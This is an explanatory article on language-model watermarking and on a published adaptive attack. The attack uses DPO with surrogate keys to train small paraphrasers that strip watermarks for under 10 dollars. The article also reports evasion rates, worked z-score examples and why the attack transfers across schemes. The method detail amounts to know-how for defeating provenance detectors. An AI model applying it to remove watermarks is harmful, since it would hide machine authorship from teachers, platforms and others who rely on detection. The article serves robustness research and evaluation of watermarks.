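# Preference-optimized paraphrasers as adaptive attacks on language model watermarks

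## What is a language model watermark, and when does it count as robust?

A language model watermark is a statistical signal hidden in the text a model writes. Readers do not notice it, but anyone with the secret key can test the text and learn, with a known chance of error, whether the model wrote it. Schools want such a test for essays, platforms want it for spam and fake news, and developers want it to keep machine-written text out of the training data for new models. Google already marks text from its Gemini models with a system called SynthID, and Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* sets out a similar commitment for Claude models launched in the European Union on or after 2 August 2026.

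A watermark is robust if it survives attempts to remove it by people who want to hide where a text came from. Diaa, Aremu and Lukas (2025), in *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Watermarks for Language Models*, put the robustness of the leading schemes in doubt. For under 10 dollars of computing, they trained small open models to paraphrase, and nearly all the paraphrases escaped detection under every watermark tested. How much that result shows depends on what the detector measures and what an attacker may know beforehand.

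### The green-list watermark

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which typically holds 50,000 tokens or more. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, and the program samples the next token from them. Often many tokens would work about equally well, and a watermark influences which one is chosen.

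The most widely studied scheme comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Later papers label it KGW or Dist-Shift; "green-list watermark" describes it better. In the version with a secret key, each new token takes four steps:

1. The program feeds the watermark key and the preceding token (or the last few) into a pseudorandom function. The output looks random, but the same key and the same tokens always give the same output.
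2. That output fixes a random split of the vocabulary into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a fixed boost to the logit of every green token.
4. It draws the next token from the altered probabilities, then starts again with a new split.

The boost affects the output only where several tokens are plausible. After "Barack", the token "Obama" is so much more probable than any other that the model generates it whether it is green or red. Passages that are memorised or follow a rigid template therefore carry little signal.

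Detection requires neither the model nor the prompt. With the key, the detector recomputes the green list at each position and counts how many tokens fall on it. A writer who knows nothing of the lists will hit green with a share of about γ of the tokens, and the test measures how far the text exceeds that share:

z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

Here T is the number of tokens scored, G is the number of those that are green, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary that is green. γT is the number of green tokens expected by chance, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number, so z is how far G exceeds γT, measured in standard deviations.

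In a hypothetical text of 200 tokens, 130 are green and γ = 0.5. The number of green tokens expected by chance is 100, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. The excess is 30, so z is about 4.2.

The p-value is the probability that an unwatermarked text would get a z-score at least this high by chance. For the invented text, it is roughly 1 in 90,000. The provider chooses a threshold and flags every text beyond it. The threshold determines the false positive rate, which is the share of unwatermarked texts wrongly flagged. Kirchenbauer and colleagues illustrate the test with a threshold of z > 4, for a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. Diaa and colleagues use a p-value threshold of 0.01, for a false positive rate of 1 in 100.

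The looser threshold makes detection harder to evade. The invented text would escape detection at z > 4 if it lost two green tokens, but at a p-value of 0.01 it would have to lose about fourteen. Real watermarked texts usually start with a much higher z-score. When Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated 200-token passages with a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a boost of 2, the passages averaged 159.5 green tokens, and the detector caught 98.4% of them at z > 4.

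The theoretical false positive rate may be unreliable because it assumes that tokens are independent and that the green-token count is normally distributed. Human writers repeat phrases, so their tokens are not independent. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article gains a green token each time it mentions Barack Obama, so Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) computes the p-value from the binomial distribution, which avoids the normal approximation but still assumes independence. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the z-test wrongly flagged 12 of 500 texts in one setting and 56 of 500 in another, both above the theoretical guarantee. Kirchenbauer and colleagues saw at most one false positive in any run of about 500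 texts, but a sample of that size is too small to confirm a rate of 3 in 100,000. The z-test is still used, for example in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026).

### Three schemes without a green list

Diaa and colleagues ran their main experiments on the green-list watermark and three others, which they call Exp, Binary and Inverse. The last three are designed to leave the model's probabilities unchanged and alter only the source of randomness used for sampling.

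Scott Aaronson devised Exp at OpenAI in 2022, and Hendrik Kirchner implemented and tested it there. In a 2026 blog post, *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, Aaronson regrets never having published a paper on it. For each candidate token, Exp derives a pseudorandom number from the key and the preceding tokens, combines it with the token's probability, and picks the token with the highest score. The detector checks whether the chosen tokens have more favourable numbers than chance would explain.

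*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2024) introduced the Binary watermark. It represents tokens as strings of bits and chooses each bit using a pseudorandom number and the model's probability for that bit. It is designed so that no feasible computation can distinguish watermarked output from ordinary output without the key, even for a user who can send the model any prompts they like. The proof assumes that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

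Inverse, described in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023), takes its random numbers from a long sequence fixed by the key, while the other schemes derive them from the preceding words. To choose each token, the program lays the token probabilities end to end in a secret order and picks the token on which the current number lands. To detect the watermark, it slides the text along the sequence to find a good match, so inserting or deleting a few words need not destroy the evidence.

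The four schemes treat the model's probabilities differently, but all are token-level watermarks, which means the signal is in the choice of individual tokens. Replacing enough of those tokens removes the signal.

### Robustness as a bound on two things at once

To estimate how many tokens an attacker must change to remove a watermark, Kirchenbauer and colleagues considered a strict version of their scheme that never produces a red token. An attacker with full knowledge of the lists changes 200 tokens in a text of 1,000. Each change can turn both that token and the next one red, because the next split depends on the changed token. That makes at most 400 red tokens, and the remaining 600 green ones still give a z of about 6.3. They concluded that removing the watermark from a long text requires changing roughly a quarter of its tokens or more.

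This is reassuring against someone who edits by hand. A paraphraser, meaning a language model that rewrites a text while keeping its meaning, can change most of the tokens in one pass. The number of edits then costs the attacker almost nothing, and what limits the attack is the damage to the text. Diaa and colleagues accordingly define robustness in terms of quality. A watermark is (ε, δ)-robust against a paraphrasing method A if

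Pr[ Verify(y) ≥ ρ and Q(x, y) > δ ] < ε, where y = A(x).

In this formula, x is the watermarked text and y is the paraphrase. Verify(y) is the detector's p-value for y, and ρ is the provider's threshold, so Verify(y) ≥ ρ means the paraphrase escapes detection. Q(x, y) scores the paraphrase's quality against the original, and δ is the lowest quality the attacker will accept. Robustness requires that the probability of a paraphrase both escaping detection and having quality of at least δ be below ε.

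An attack has to evade the detector and keep the quality of the text acceptable in the same rewrite. Random words would escape any detector but be useless to the attacker. An evasion rate, the share of watermarked texts that the detector no longer flags after an attack, measures only evasion. Accounting for quality as well can change which attack looks best. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MarkSec*, compared several removal attacks on a standard collection of web text. An attack called SIRA, which rewrites only suspicious-looking passages, removed the most watermarks, but simply asking a language model to rewrite the whole text performed best when they counted only rewrites of acceptable quality.

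Diaa and colleagues also state the definition in words, as a guarantee that any high-quality paraphrase keeps the watermark with probability at least 1 − ε. This is stronger than the formula. Suppose a paraphraser ruins nine texts in ten, and the tenth is always good and free of the watermark. The formula gives a probability of 0.1, even though no good paraphrase keeps the watermark. An attacker can read the results, discard the bad ones and try again, so the version in words is closer to what a provider needs.

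Robustness is also defined relative to the method A. A watermark that is robust against one paraphraser can fail against another. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that under certain conditions no watermark withstands every attack, so a claim of robustness has to specify the attacks it covers.

### What an attacker can reach and what an attacker knows

Diaa and colleagues sort attackers by three kinds of access, none of which includes the watermark key.

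Attackers differ in their access to the provider's model. A white-box attacker has the model's parameters, a black-box attacker can send it prompts and collect the answers, and a no-box attacker has only the watermarked text. Black-box access is valuable because the green-list watermark always favours the same tokens after the same context. With enough samples, an attacker can count which tokens follow which contexts and estimate the green lists without the key. Longer contexts make this harder, but they also make the watermark more vulnerable to edits. If the five preceding tokens determine each green list, changing one token changes the lists for the next five.

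An online attacker, unlike an offline one, can submit a draft to the detector, see whether it is flagged, and revise it. Providers therefore have a reason to limit queries, but limits also shut out the teachers and moderators the watermark is meant to help. According to Aaronson, Google heavily restricts who can run its detector. Anthropic has said that anyone will be able to check text for Claude's watermark.

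The third kind is knowledge of the algorithm. Diaa and colleagues call an attack adaptive if its designer knows how the provider generates keys, embeds the watermark and detects it, but does not know the key. A non-adaptive attack is designed without that knowledge. *Mark My Words* (Piet, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of watermarking schemes, instead uses "adaptive" for attackers who query the detector.

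Diaa and colleagues study attackers who are no-box and offline, which is the weakest position on the first two counts. If even these attackers succeed, a provider can hardly expect to stop anyone with more access. The only advantage the attackers get is knowledge of the algorithm, which is a fair assumption. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public. A provider can replace a leaked key in minutes but cannot make a leaked algorithm secret again, and too many people build and run a detector for its workings to stay secret for long. The inventors of all four schemes have already described them openly, and Aaronson writes in his post that Claude's watermark is a variant of SynthID, which is a published design.

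An attacker who knows the algorithm but not the provider's key cannot tell which tokens are green. However, they can generate a surrogate key, use it to watermark their own model's output, and test which paraphrases evade their own detector.

### Robustness tests before 2024

Early tests did not give the attacker this kind of practice. In the simplest tests, researchers edited words. Piet and colleagues removed, duplicated and swapped words at random, replaced words with synonyms, added typos, expanded contractions and put everything in lower case. Kuditipudi and colleagues also made random edits. With two models, a variant of their scheme that samples much as Exp does was still detectable from 35 tokens after they had corrupted 40 to 50% of the tokens.

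Back-translation, which translates a text into another language and back, changes more of the wording. The same variant remained detectable after a round trip through French or Russian when the detector had 50 tokens. Detection was weaker for answers to ordinary user instructions, where the model has less freedom in choosing words. Even before any attack, only about a quarter of those answers were detectable at a p-value of 0.01.

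The strongest tests used language models as paraphrasers. Piet and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to rephrase watermarked text and found that it removed only half of the watermarks from the best scheme. The other standard paraphraser was DIPPER, an 11-billion-parameter model that Krishna and colleagues trained in 2023. It rewrites text without the key, feedback from a detector or any other information about the watermark. Neither model was trained against these watermarks, so the tests show how much of the signal survives ordinary rewriting.

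Two arguments made such tests seem sufficient. Kirchenbauer and colleagues reasoned that an attacker must paraphrase with a weaker model than the watermarked one and will therefore lose fluency, since anyone with an equally strong model could use it to write the text and avoid the watermark. This assumes that rewriting a good text takes about as much ability as composing it, which is far from obvious. Piet and colleagues argued that a student who cheats to save time will not mount a technically sophisticated attack. But a paraphraser needs to be trained only once, and whoever trains it can give it to the student, who then just pastes in the essay.

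## How does preference optimization train a paraphraser to remove watermarks?

The attackers that Diaa and colleagues study know how the watermark works, but they have neither the key nor the detector, so they cannot check whether a paraphrase has removed the provider's watermark. They also have not collected any watermarked text from the provider. Instead, they build their own copy of the watermarking system and train the paraphraser on that. The first version of the paper, *Optimizing Adaptive Attacks against Content Watermarks for Language Models* (Diaa, Aremu and Lukas, 2024), allowed the attackers to query the provider's model. The final version does not, but the training procedure stayed the same because it never used that model.

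### Practising on surrogate keys

The attackers watermark text from a small open model with a surrogate key. Because they hold that key, they can test as many paraphrases as they like for the watermark. In Diaa and colleagues' experiments, the same model also paraphrases the text.

The surrogate key is almost certainly different from the provider's. A paraphraser trained with only one key might learn to avoid the tokens that key makes green, which wouldn't help against a provider with different lists. So the attackers generate a new key for every training text. Memorising lists doesn't help then, because a token that is green in one text may be red in the next. The paraphraser has to learn changes that work under most keys, such as breaking up the original's word sequences, which are mostly green under the key used to generate them.

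The provider's key is drawn at random by the same procedure as the training keys, so a paraphraser that succeeds on average over keys should usually succeed against it. But the attackers also don't know the provider's model, which is larger and writes differently from the one they practised on. They can't measure how much this difference matters, but the researchers can because they act as both provider and attacker.

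### The objective

Diaa and colleagues express the attackers' aim as a quantity to maximise. In simplified notation, it is

max over θ of E[ Verify(y) + Q(x, y) ].

Here θ stands for the paraphraser's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and E is an average over random surrogate keys, prompts and the short messages that some watermarks encode. For each draw, the small model answers the prompt with a watermarked text x, and the paraphraser turns x into y. As in the definition of robustness, Verify(y) is the detector's p-value and Q(x, y) is the quality score.

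A high p-value helps the attackers because the detector flags texts with low p-values. If the test is well calibrated, the p-values of unwatermarked texts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a paraphrase with a p-value of 0.4 looks like unwatermarked text to the detector.

The sum is a looser goal than the one in the definition of robustness, which requires a successful attack to evade the detector and preserve quality. Suppose one paraphrase has a p-value of 0.005 and a quality of 0.95, and another has a p-value of 0.3 and a quality of 0.6. The first has the higher sum, 0.955 against 0.9, but a detector with a threshold of 0.01 catches only the first. In practice the attackers avoid this problem by applying a separate threshold to each quantity when they select training examples.

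### Why ordinary training fails

Neural networks usually learn by gradient descent, which calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the score, then moves all the parameters slightly in the direction that improves it. This requires a score that varies smoothly with the parameters. The score here does not, because a tiny change in a parameter shifts the probabilities of the next token slightly, but the token drawn either stays the same or switches to another one. The detector may also compute its p-value through steps that have no useful gradient, such as looking up whether each token is green.

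Images pose less of a problem, and the team attacked image watermarks first. In *Leveraging Optimization for Adaptive Attacks on Image Watermarks*, Lukas, Diaa and colleagues (2023) maximised nearly the same sum, averaged over surrogate keys. Having an objective let a computer search for the attack, whereas researchers who had previously broken watermarks on image classifiers with adaptive attacks had to design each attack by hand for one scheme.

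Pixel values can change by tiny amounts, so the team could use gradients when the detector provided them. Two of the five schemes had detectors that did not, so the team trained a neural network to read the hidden message from watermarked images and used it as a differentiable stand-in for the key. One of their attacks adds faint noise to each image. The other tunes an image compressor once and then passes any image through it. With the better attack for each scheme, the detectors caught at most 6.3% of the images at a false positive rate of 1%, after less than an hour of optimization on one GPU.

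A single surrogate key was enough for this. Lukas and colleagues (ICLR 2024) took that as a sign of a design flaw, because the choice of key seemed to make little difference. The noise attack failed against two schemes, and they suspected that the keys of those schemes were so random that an attack optimized against one key would work poorly against others. That is a reason to use many keys, as the later attack on text does.

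When gradients are unavailable for text, the usual alternative is reinforcement learning, in which a model generates outputs and training gradually makes the high-scoring ones more likely. This works with any score, but it can be unstable and needs more computing power than these attackers have. They instead use a method that learns from pairs of examples and needs less computing power.

### Preference pairs

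A preference pair consists of two paraphrases of the same watermarked text, one marked as better. To collect pairs, the attackers first discard any practice text whose watermark their own detector misses. The untrained paraphraser then rewrites each remaining text several times. A rewrite is labelled "chosen" if the surrogate watermark is gone and its quality passes a threshold, and "rejected" otherwise. The attackers match each chosen rewrite with a rejected one, or with the watermarked original if they run out of rejected rewrites.

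Diaa and colleagues describe the rejected examples as paraphrases that keep the watermark, but their procedure also rejects paraphrases that lose the watermark and read badly. Training on the pairs should therefore make the model somewhat less likely to evade detection by writing nonsense.

The attackers use a watermark detector and an automatic quality score to choose the preferred paraphrase in each pair, so they can produce thousands of pairs without human judges. Developers usually train chatbots on people's preferences between two answers, which are slow and expensive to collect.

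The procedure depends on the untrained paraphraser succeeding some of the time. If every rewrite of a text fails, that text yields no preference pair to train on. Training therefore teaches the paraphraser to do routinely what it already does occasionally. If the untrained model never removed a particular watermark, the attackers would have no chosen examples.

### What Direct Preference Optimization does with the pairs

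*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, the method that Diaa and colleagues use. DPO makes the chosen outputs more probable relative to the rejected ones. Diaa and colleagues class it as reinforcement learning, whereas Rafailov and colleagues present it as an alternative to reinforcement learning.

The method starts from a standard goal: earn a high reward without moving too far from the model as it was before training, called the reference model. The best possible model for this goal has a known form. It takes the reference model's probability for each output y and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward r:

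π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ).

Here π is the trained model, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets how strongly training keeps π close to π_ref. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged the formula to express the reward in terms of the probabilities the two models assign to an output. The more probable the trained model makes an output relative to the reference model, the higher the implied reward. The expression also contains a term that depends only on x, but this cancels when two outputs for the same x are compared. This removes the need to train a separate model to predict rewards.

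For a chosen paraphrase y⁺ and a rejected paraphrase y⁻ of the same text, the quantity to minimise is

loss = −log σ( β log[π(y⁺ | x) / π_ref(y⁺ | x)] − β log[π(y⁻ | x) / π_ref(y⁻ | x)] ),

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Before training, π equals π_ref, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If the chosen paraphrase then becomes twice as probable and the rejected one half as probable, with β set to 1 for simplicity, σ gives 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.22. Pairs that the model still ranks the wrong way round have the most influence on each update. When Rafailov and colleagues left out this weighting, the model's output could degenerate.

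The loss solves the gradient problem because it uses existing texts, and the probability that a model assigns to a fixed text varies smoothly with the model's parameters. The training program never has to differentiate the detector, which only helps sort the examples before the loss is computed.

### Building the selection into the model

While collecting pairs, the attackers can write many paraphrases of a text and keep the best. They cannot do this with a text from the provider, because without the provider's key they cannot tell which paraphrases have lost the watermark. Suppose each attempt by an untrained paraphraser has an independent 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one of eight paraphrases succeeds is then 94%. An attacker with the key can identify a successful paraphrase, but an attacker without it has to choose blindly, so the chance of success remains 30%.

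An experiment in *OpenMarkX* (2025), which proposes a watermark for openly released models, shows how much selecting among rewrites can help an attacker. Attackers who had the detector or the key generated eight rewrites of each text and kept the one with the weakest watermark signal. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught 0% of the texts with a green-list watermark and 3% of those with the paper's own watermark. According to the paper, attackers are unlikely to have this much access in practice.

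Training can provide some of this benefit without the key. The paraphraser learns to write, at the first attempt, the kind of text that selection would have kept. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) trained a model to imitate selection because generating N outputs and keeping the best takes N times as much computation as generating one. In their experiments on film reviews and summaries, the model came close to matching real selection. Diaa and colleagues' attackers have more to gain from imitation because they cannot select outputs at all during an attack.

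### What the pairs leave out

The DPO loss has no term for quality, so quality affects training only through the choice of pairs, and only as a pass or a fail. A paraphrase that barely reaches the quality threshold counts as much as an excellent one, and an excellent paraphrase that keeps the watermark counts as a failure. The reference model offers some indirect protection. Training starts from this fluent model, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes how comparison with it limits how far the trained model can drift. Even so, the trained model can still produce a fluent paraphrase that omits a fact.

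The objective also does not penalise brevity, although a shorter text is easier to get past the detector. In the green-list test, a text with 65% green tokens and γ = 0.5 has a z-score of 4.2 at 200 tokens but only 3.0 at 100, because a smaller sample is weaker evidence. Unless short paraphrases receive lower quality scores, they are more likely to be among the chosen examples. Diaa and colleagues suspect that this is why their trained paraphrasers write slightly shorter texts than the untrained one, and suggest that different rules for choosing pairs could correct it.

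### The cost of an attack

Collecting 7,000 pairs against the green-list watermark took less than 5 GPU hours on Nvidia A100 processors, and training a 7-billion-parameter paraphraser on them took about 2 more. At the cloud prices of the time, the whole process cost less than 10 dollars.

Diaa and colleagues estimate that writing the paraphrases takes 1.5 GPU hours of this time for the green-list watermark and half an hour for Inverse, with detection and quality scoring taking the rest. Writing takes longer for the green-list watermark because the untrained paraphraser fails against it more often, so the attackers have to generate more text for each success. A more robust watermark therefore increases the compute needed for the attack, but tripling such a small amount is unlikely to deter an attacker.

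The 10 dollars cover only the computing for one run. For most people, the skill and time needed to set up the system would be the larger obstacle.

### The decision to release the paraphrasers

Diaa and colleagues removed that obstacle by publishing their trained paraphrasers. They hoped designers would test new watermarks against them and build schemes that make such attacks less effective or more expensive. They acknowledged that people could misuse the models against watermarks already in use, but argued that those deployments were still experimental and that the benefit outweighed the harm. MBZUAI's *Challenging the promise of invisible ink in the era of large models* (2025), an article from the university where Aremu and Lukas work, also presents the release as a way to let others start testing immediately.

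For the image attack, by contrast, Lukas and colleagues had kept their code private to make misuse harder and offered to consider individual requests, even though they too described watermarking as experimental and saw no security impact at the time.

The argument for releasing the paraphrasers because text watermarks were only deployed experimentally has weakened since 2025, now that Anthropic has joined Google in committing to watermark text. A stronger argument is that the attack takes few resources. A capable attacker could have rebuilt the paraphrasers from the published description, so keeping them private would mainly have hindered people without the skill to do so and researchers who wanted a ready-made test.

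Some later researchers test watermarks against trained attacks. *Learning to Follow In-Context Watermark Instructions via Self-Distillation* (2026) includes an attack trained to remove watermarks, alongside the usual paraphrasing and back-translation. *RLCracker* uses reinforcement learning to search for worst-case attacks, on the grounds that existing evaluations are still too weak.

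## How often does the trained paraphraser evade detection, and why does it transfer?

Diaa and colleagues tested their paraphrasers on 296 prompts from the benchmark of Piet and colleagues: 100 book reports, 96 short stories and 100 fake news stories about meetings between politicians. They had trained the paraphrasers on 1,000 other prompts. They watermarked text from two of Meta's open models, Llama2-13b and Llama3.1-70b, and attacked it with Llama2 and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. A paraphrase counted as evading detection if its p-value was at least 0.01. All these models date from 2023 and 2024, so the results describe the attacks and watermarks of that time.

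### Evasion rates

A Llama2-7b paraphraser trained on the provider's own scheme evaded detection at least 96.6% of the time against Llama2-13b, whichever of the four schemes the provider used. The detector therefore caught at most about 10 of 296 texts. Paraphrasers trained on a different scheme evaded detection at least 94.3% of the time, so the detector caught at most about 17.

Training on Exp alone gave evasion rates of at least 97.0% on all four schemes, and training on all four together gave at least 96.3%. With 296 texts, a rate near 97% has a margin of error of about two percentage points, so these small differences may be due to chance. Training against some watermark mattered, but knowing which one the provider used seems to have helped little.

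The tests on Llama3.1-70b with the Exp watermark show how much training adds:

| Attack | Evasion rate |
|---|---|
| Word edits (contractions, swaps, synonyms) | under 20% |
| Untrained Llama2-7b | 61.8% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 86.1% |
| Llama2-7b trained on Binary | 90.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7b trained on Exp | 97.3% |
| Llama2-7b trained on Inverse | 97.6% |

The fairest comparison is between versions of the same model. When the untrained Llama2-7b paraphrased the 296 texts, the detector caught about 113 of them. It caught only 7 after the model was trained on Inverse and 27 after it was trained on Binary. The difference between 7 and 27 is too large to be luck, so the choice of training watermark can affect how often the paraphraser evades detection, even though every choice helped.

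Qwen2.5 paraphrasers with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters evaded detection at similar rates, and the larger ones differed mainly in writing better text. MBZUAI points out that the provider's model was 46 times the size of a 1.5-billion-parameter paraphraser.

Newer work suggests that watermarks have not become much harder to remove since then. In *OpenMarkX*, a single ordinary rewrite by Qwen3.5-9B left only 25 to 32% of texts detectable, although those watermarks were trained into open models and may be weaker. In *The Mark Fades*, Zhao, Zhao and colleagues report over 90% success against Qwen3 models with an attack that needs no training. *LLM Watermark Evasion via Bias Inversion* (2025) retrained Diaa and colleagues' attack on Llama-3.1-8B and found that two newer attacks, which do not require knowledge of the watermarking scheme, evaded detection more often than it did.

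### A worked example

Diaa and colleagues published token counts for a few texts, including a report on *Don Quixote* that Llama2-13b wrote with the green-list watermark. The z-scores below are calculated from those counts with γ = 0.5, as in the experiments.

| Text | Green tokens | Red tokens | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarked original | 463 | 41 | 18.8 |
| Paraphrase by untrained Llama2-7b | 301 | 201 | 4.5 |
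| Paraphrase by trained Llama2-7b | 201 | 240 | −1.9 |

The trained paraphrase has 441 tokens, of which about 220.5 would be green by chance, with a standard deviation of 10.5. It has 201 green tokens, which gives a z-score of −1.9. A p-value of 0.01 corresponds to a z-score of about 2.3, so the detector easily catches the untrained paraphrase but misses the trained one by a wide margin.

The opening sentences show why. The untrained model changed "enthralled" to "captivated" but copied "is a groundbreaking masterpiece of literature that has". The trained model began with "Spain has been blessed with a literary treasure" and changed "400 years" to "four centuries".

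Copied phrases matter because, in these experiments, the three preceding tokens determine each green list. A token is sure to keep its colour only if the paraphraser copies it together with the three tokens before it. Otherwise, it has an even chance of being green. In the original, 92% of the tokens are green, compared with 60% in the untrained model's paraphrase. If 92% of the tokens copied with their contexts are green, and half of the rest are, then the untrained model copied about a quarter of its tokens with their contexts.

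The trained paraphrase has fewer green tokens than red ones, but this doesn't necessarily mean the model can recognise green tokens, because about 3 in 100 unwatermarked texts would score as low by chance.

The attack sometimes fails. When paraphrasing a story about a Dr. Brainiac who cannot get her paper published, the paraphraser trained on the green-list watermark produced 180 green tokens and 117 red ones, which gives a z-score of about 3.7, high enough to be detected. Paraphrases of the same story by the untrained model (z = −0.2) and by a model trained on Exp (z = 0.5) evade detection. Diaa and colleagues describe the case as rare and say they picked it by hand.

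The failed paraphrase was also much shorter than the original, at 297 tokens against 510. Shortening usually helps an attacker. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) found that GPT sometimes cut longer texts by more than half when paraphrasing them, which made the watermark harder to detect. In this case, the shorter text was still detected because too much of the watermark signal remained.

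### Does a stronger watermark help?

A provider can strengthen the green-list watermark by raising the boost it gives green tokens. Diaa and colleagues trained their paraphrasers at a boost of 4 and tested them at four settings, since a real attacker would not know the provider's choice. The table gives the evasion rates at 512 tokens.

| Boost | No attack | Untrained Llama2-7b | Trained on Exp | Trained on green-list |
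|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.96 |

The final version of the paper appears to swap the labels for evasion and quality. As printed, 95% of unaltered watermarked texts at a boost of 4 would evade the detector, and their quality would be zero. In the 2024 version, Diaa and colleagues gave the same numbers, but the caption put quality first and evasion second. The table above uses that order because the numbers make sense that way.

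At a boost of 1, the watermark is so weak that 72% of texts go undetected without any attack. Raising the boost lowers the untrained model's evasion rate from 96% to 60%, but the trained models' rates stay at 95% or above.

This fits the explanation based on copying. A stronger boost puts more green tokens in the original, so each copied phrase carries more evidence of the watermark, but it has no effect on phrases the paraphraser writes itself. The provider also can't keep raising the boost without lowering text quality. The quality score of the watermarked text fell from 0.95 at a boost of 4 to 0.71 at a boost of 8.

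### How close the attack comes to its ceiling

At a false positive rate of 1%, an attack that removed every trace of the watermark would evade detection 99% of the time, because the detector would still flag 1% of texts by mistake. The trained paraphrasers come within a few percentage points of that.

At a false positive rate of 10%, the detector should flag 10% of unwatermarked texts, so the highest evasion rate to expect is 90%. The attack evaded detection 80% of the time against the green-list watermark and 77% against Exp, still better than every other attack in the comparison.

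The gap and the p-values both suggest that some of the watermark signal survives. For paraphrases of green-list text about 500 tokens long, the median p-value was about 0.4 with the trained paraphraser and 0.10 with the untrained one. The expected median for unwatermarked text is 0.5.

Such a weak signal is of little use for judging a single text, and a provider that used the 10% threshold would accuse one in ten innocent writers. It could be more useful across many texts from one source. Suppose a detector flags 20 of an account's 100 posts, when 10 would be expected by chance. If the posts are independent, the probability of at least 20 chance flags is about 1 in 500. Diaa and colleagues did not test this kind of pooling.

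All of this assumes that the p-values are well calibrated, but repeated phrases can make them too low. Fernandez, Chaffin and colleagues (2023), in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models*, measured this effect on 100,000 unwatermarked Wikipedia passages with ten different keys. The z-test flagged far more passages than the theory predicted, and one passage full of repeated tokens got a p-value of 10⁻²¹. The false positive rates matched the theory only when the detector used exact formulas and counted each repeated sequence once.

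The main experiments used detectors from Piet and colleagues' benchmark, which uses exact formulas for the green-list and Exp schemes. Those formulas alone do not ensure that a detector's actual false positive rate matches its setting. If a detector set to 10% in fact flags 15% of ordinary texts, the ceiling on evasion is 85% rather than 90%, which halves the gap between the ceiling and the paraphraser's evasion rate for the green-list watermark.

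To settle whether the detections that remain after paraphrasing come from the watermark, one could paraphrase unwatermarked text with the same trained model and count how often the detector flags it. Diaa and colleagues do not report this control. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026), which proposes a watermark for models that route each token through a few of many sub-networks, includes a similar control for ordinary paraphrasing. Its detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased unwatermarked texts, against 34.9% and 57.0% of paraphrased watermarked texts from two models, so the remaining detections clearly came from the watermark.

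### Why training on one watermark works against others

Toluwani Aremu, one of the attack's designers, told MBZUAI that after learning to dodge one watermark "you can dodge the rest almost for free". The attack transfers because all four schemes are token-level watermarks, so replacing enough tokens defeats any of them. MBZUAI's article attributes the transfer to all four schemes altering token probabilities, but only the green-list watermark is designed to do that.

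The schemes may have been even more alike in the experiments than in their original designs. Piet and colleagues' software lets a researcher combine any rule for choosing tokens with any source of randomness. The settings that Diaa and colleagues list appear to give all four schemes the same source, a sliding window of the three preceding tokens. If so, breaking up runs of four tokens would remove most of the evidence of the watermark in all four. The original Inverse scheme takes its random numbers from a fixed sequence, so the high evasion rate against Inverse here may not carry over to it.

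To see what the paraphraser had learned, Diaa and colleagues compared its output with the watermarked originals. They measured the overlap in n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens:

overlap = (n-grams found in both texts) / (n-grams found in either text).

A trained Qwen2.5-3b had lower n-gram overlap with the original text than its untrained version, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o at every n-gram length tested. It also had a much higher edit distance and evasion rate than the untrained version. Edit distance here is the number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the paraphrase, divided by the combined length of the two texts.

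These measurements show that the trained model copies less, but they do not prove that this is why it evades detection. Diaa and colleagues note that the results of this kind of training are hard to interpret. They conjecture that a paraphraser can learn to avoid repeating token sequences, to find replacements that do little harm to quality, such as uncommon words or sentence structures, and to judge how much it must change the text to evade detection under an average key.

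The first of these is probably the most important for transfer, since it works against any scheme that ties its signal to short runs of tokens. It would also explain why training on the provider's own scheme brought so little extra benefit. One could test this by training a paraphraser to avoid copying phrases, without using a watermark detector, which Diaa and colleagues did not try. If that paraphraser evaded detection equally well, attackers would not need to know any watermarking algorithm.

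### Tests on SynthID, Unigram and SIR

Unigram, SIR and SynthID are a harder test of transfer because the first two do not tie the signal to the exact preceding tokens. Unigram uses the same green list at every position, so a green word that the paraphraser copies stays green wherever it appears. SIR chooses green tokens based on the meaning of the preceding text, so a paraphrase should produce similar green lists, as *OpenStamp* (2026) explains. SynthID picks each token through a tournament between candidates, decided by pseudorandom scores.

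Diaa and colleagues reused a Qwen2.5-3b paraphraser trained on Exp and trained another on Unigram. They compared both with GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, the untrained model and simple word edits. Against SynthID, Unigram and Exp, at least one of the trained paraphrasers matched or beat each other attack on both evasion and text quality. Against SIR and the green-list watermark, GPT-4o was also among the best options because it wrote better text, but it evaded detection less than 90% of the time.

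The detection scores for Unigram show the effect most clearly. Watermarked texts scored around 5. Deleting words did not change the scores, and substituting words lowered them moderately. Paraphrases by untrained models scored around 1, and paraphrases by both trained models scored around −1.

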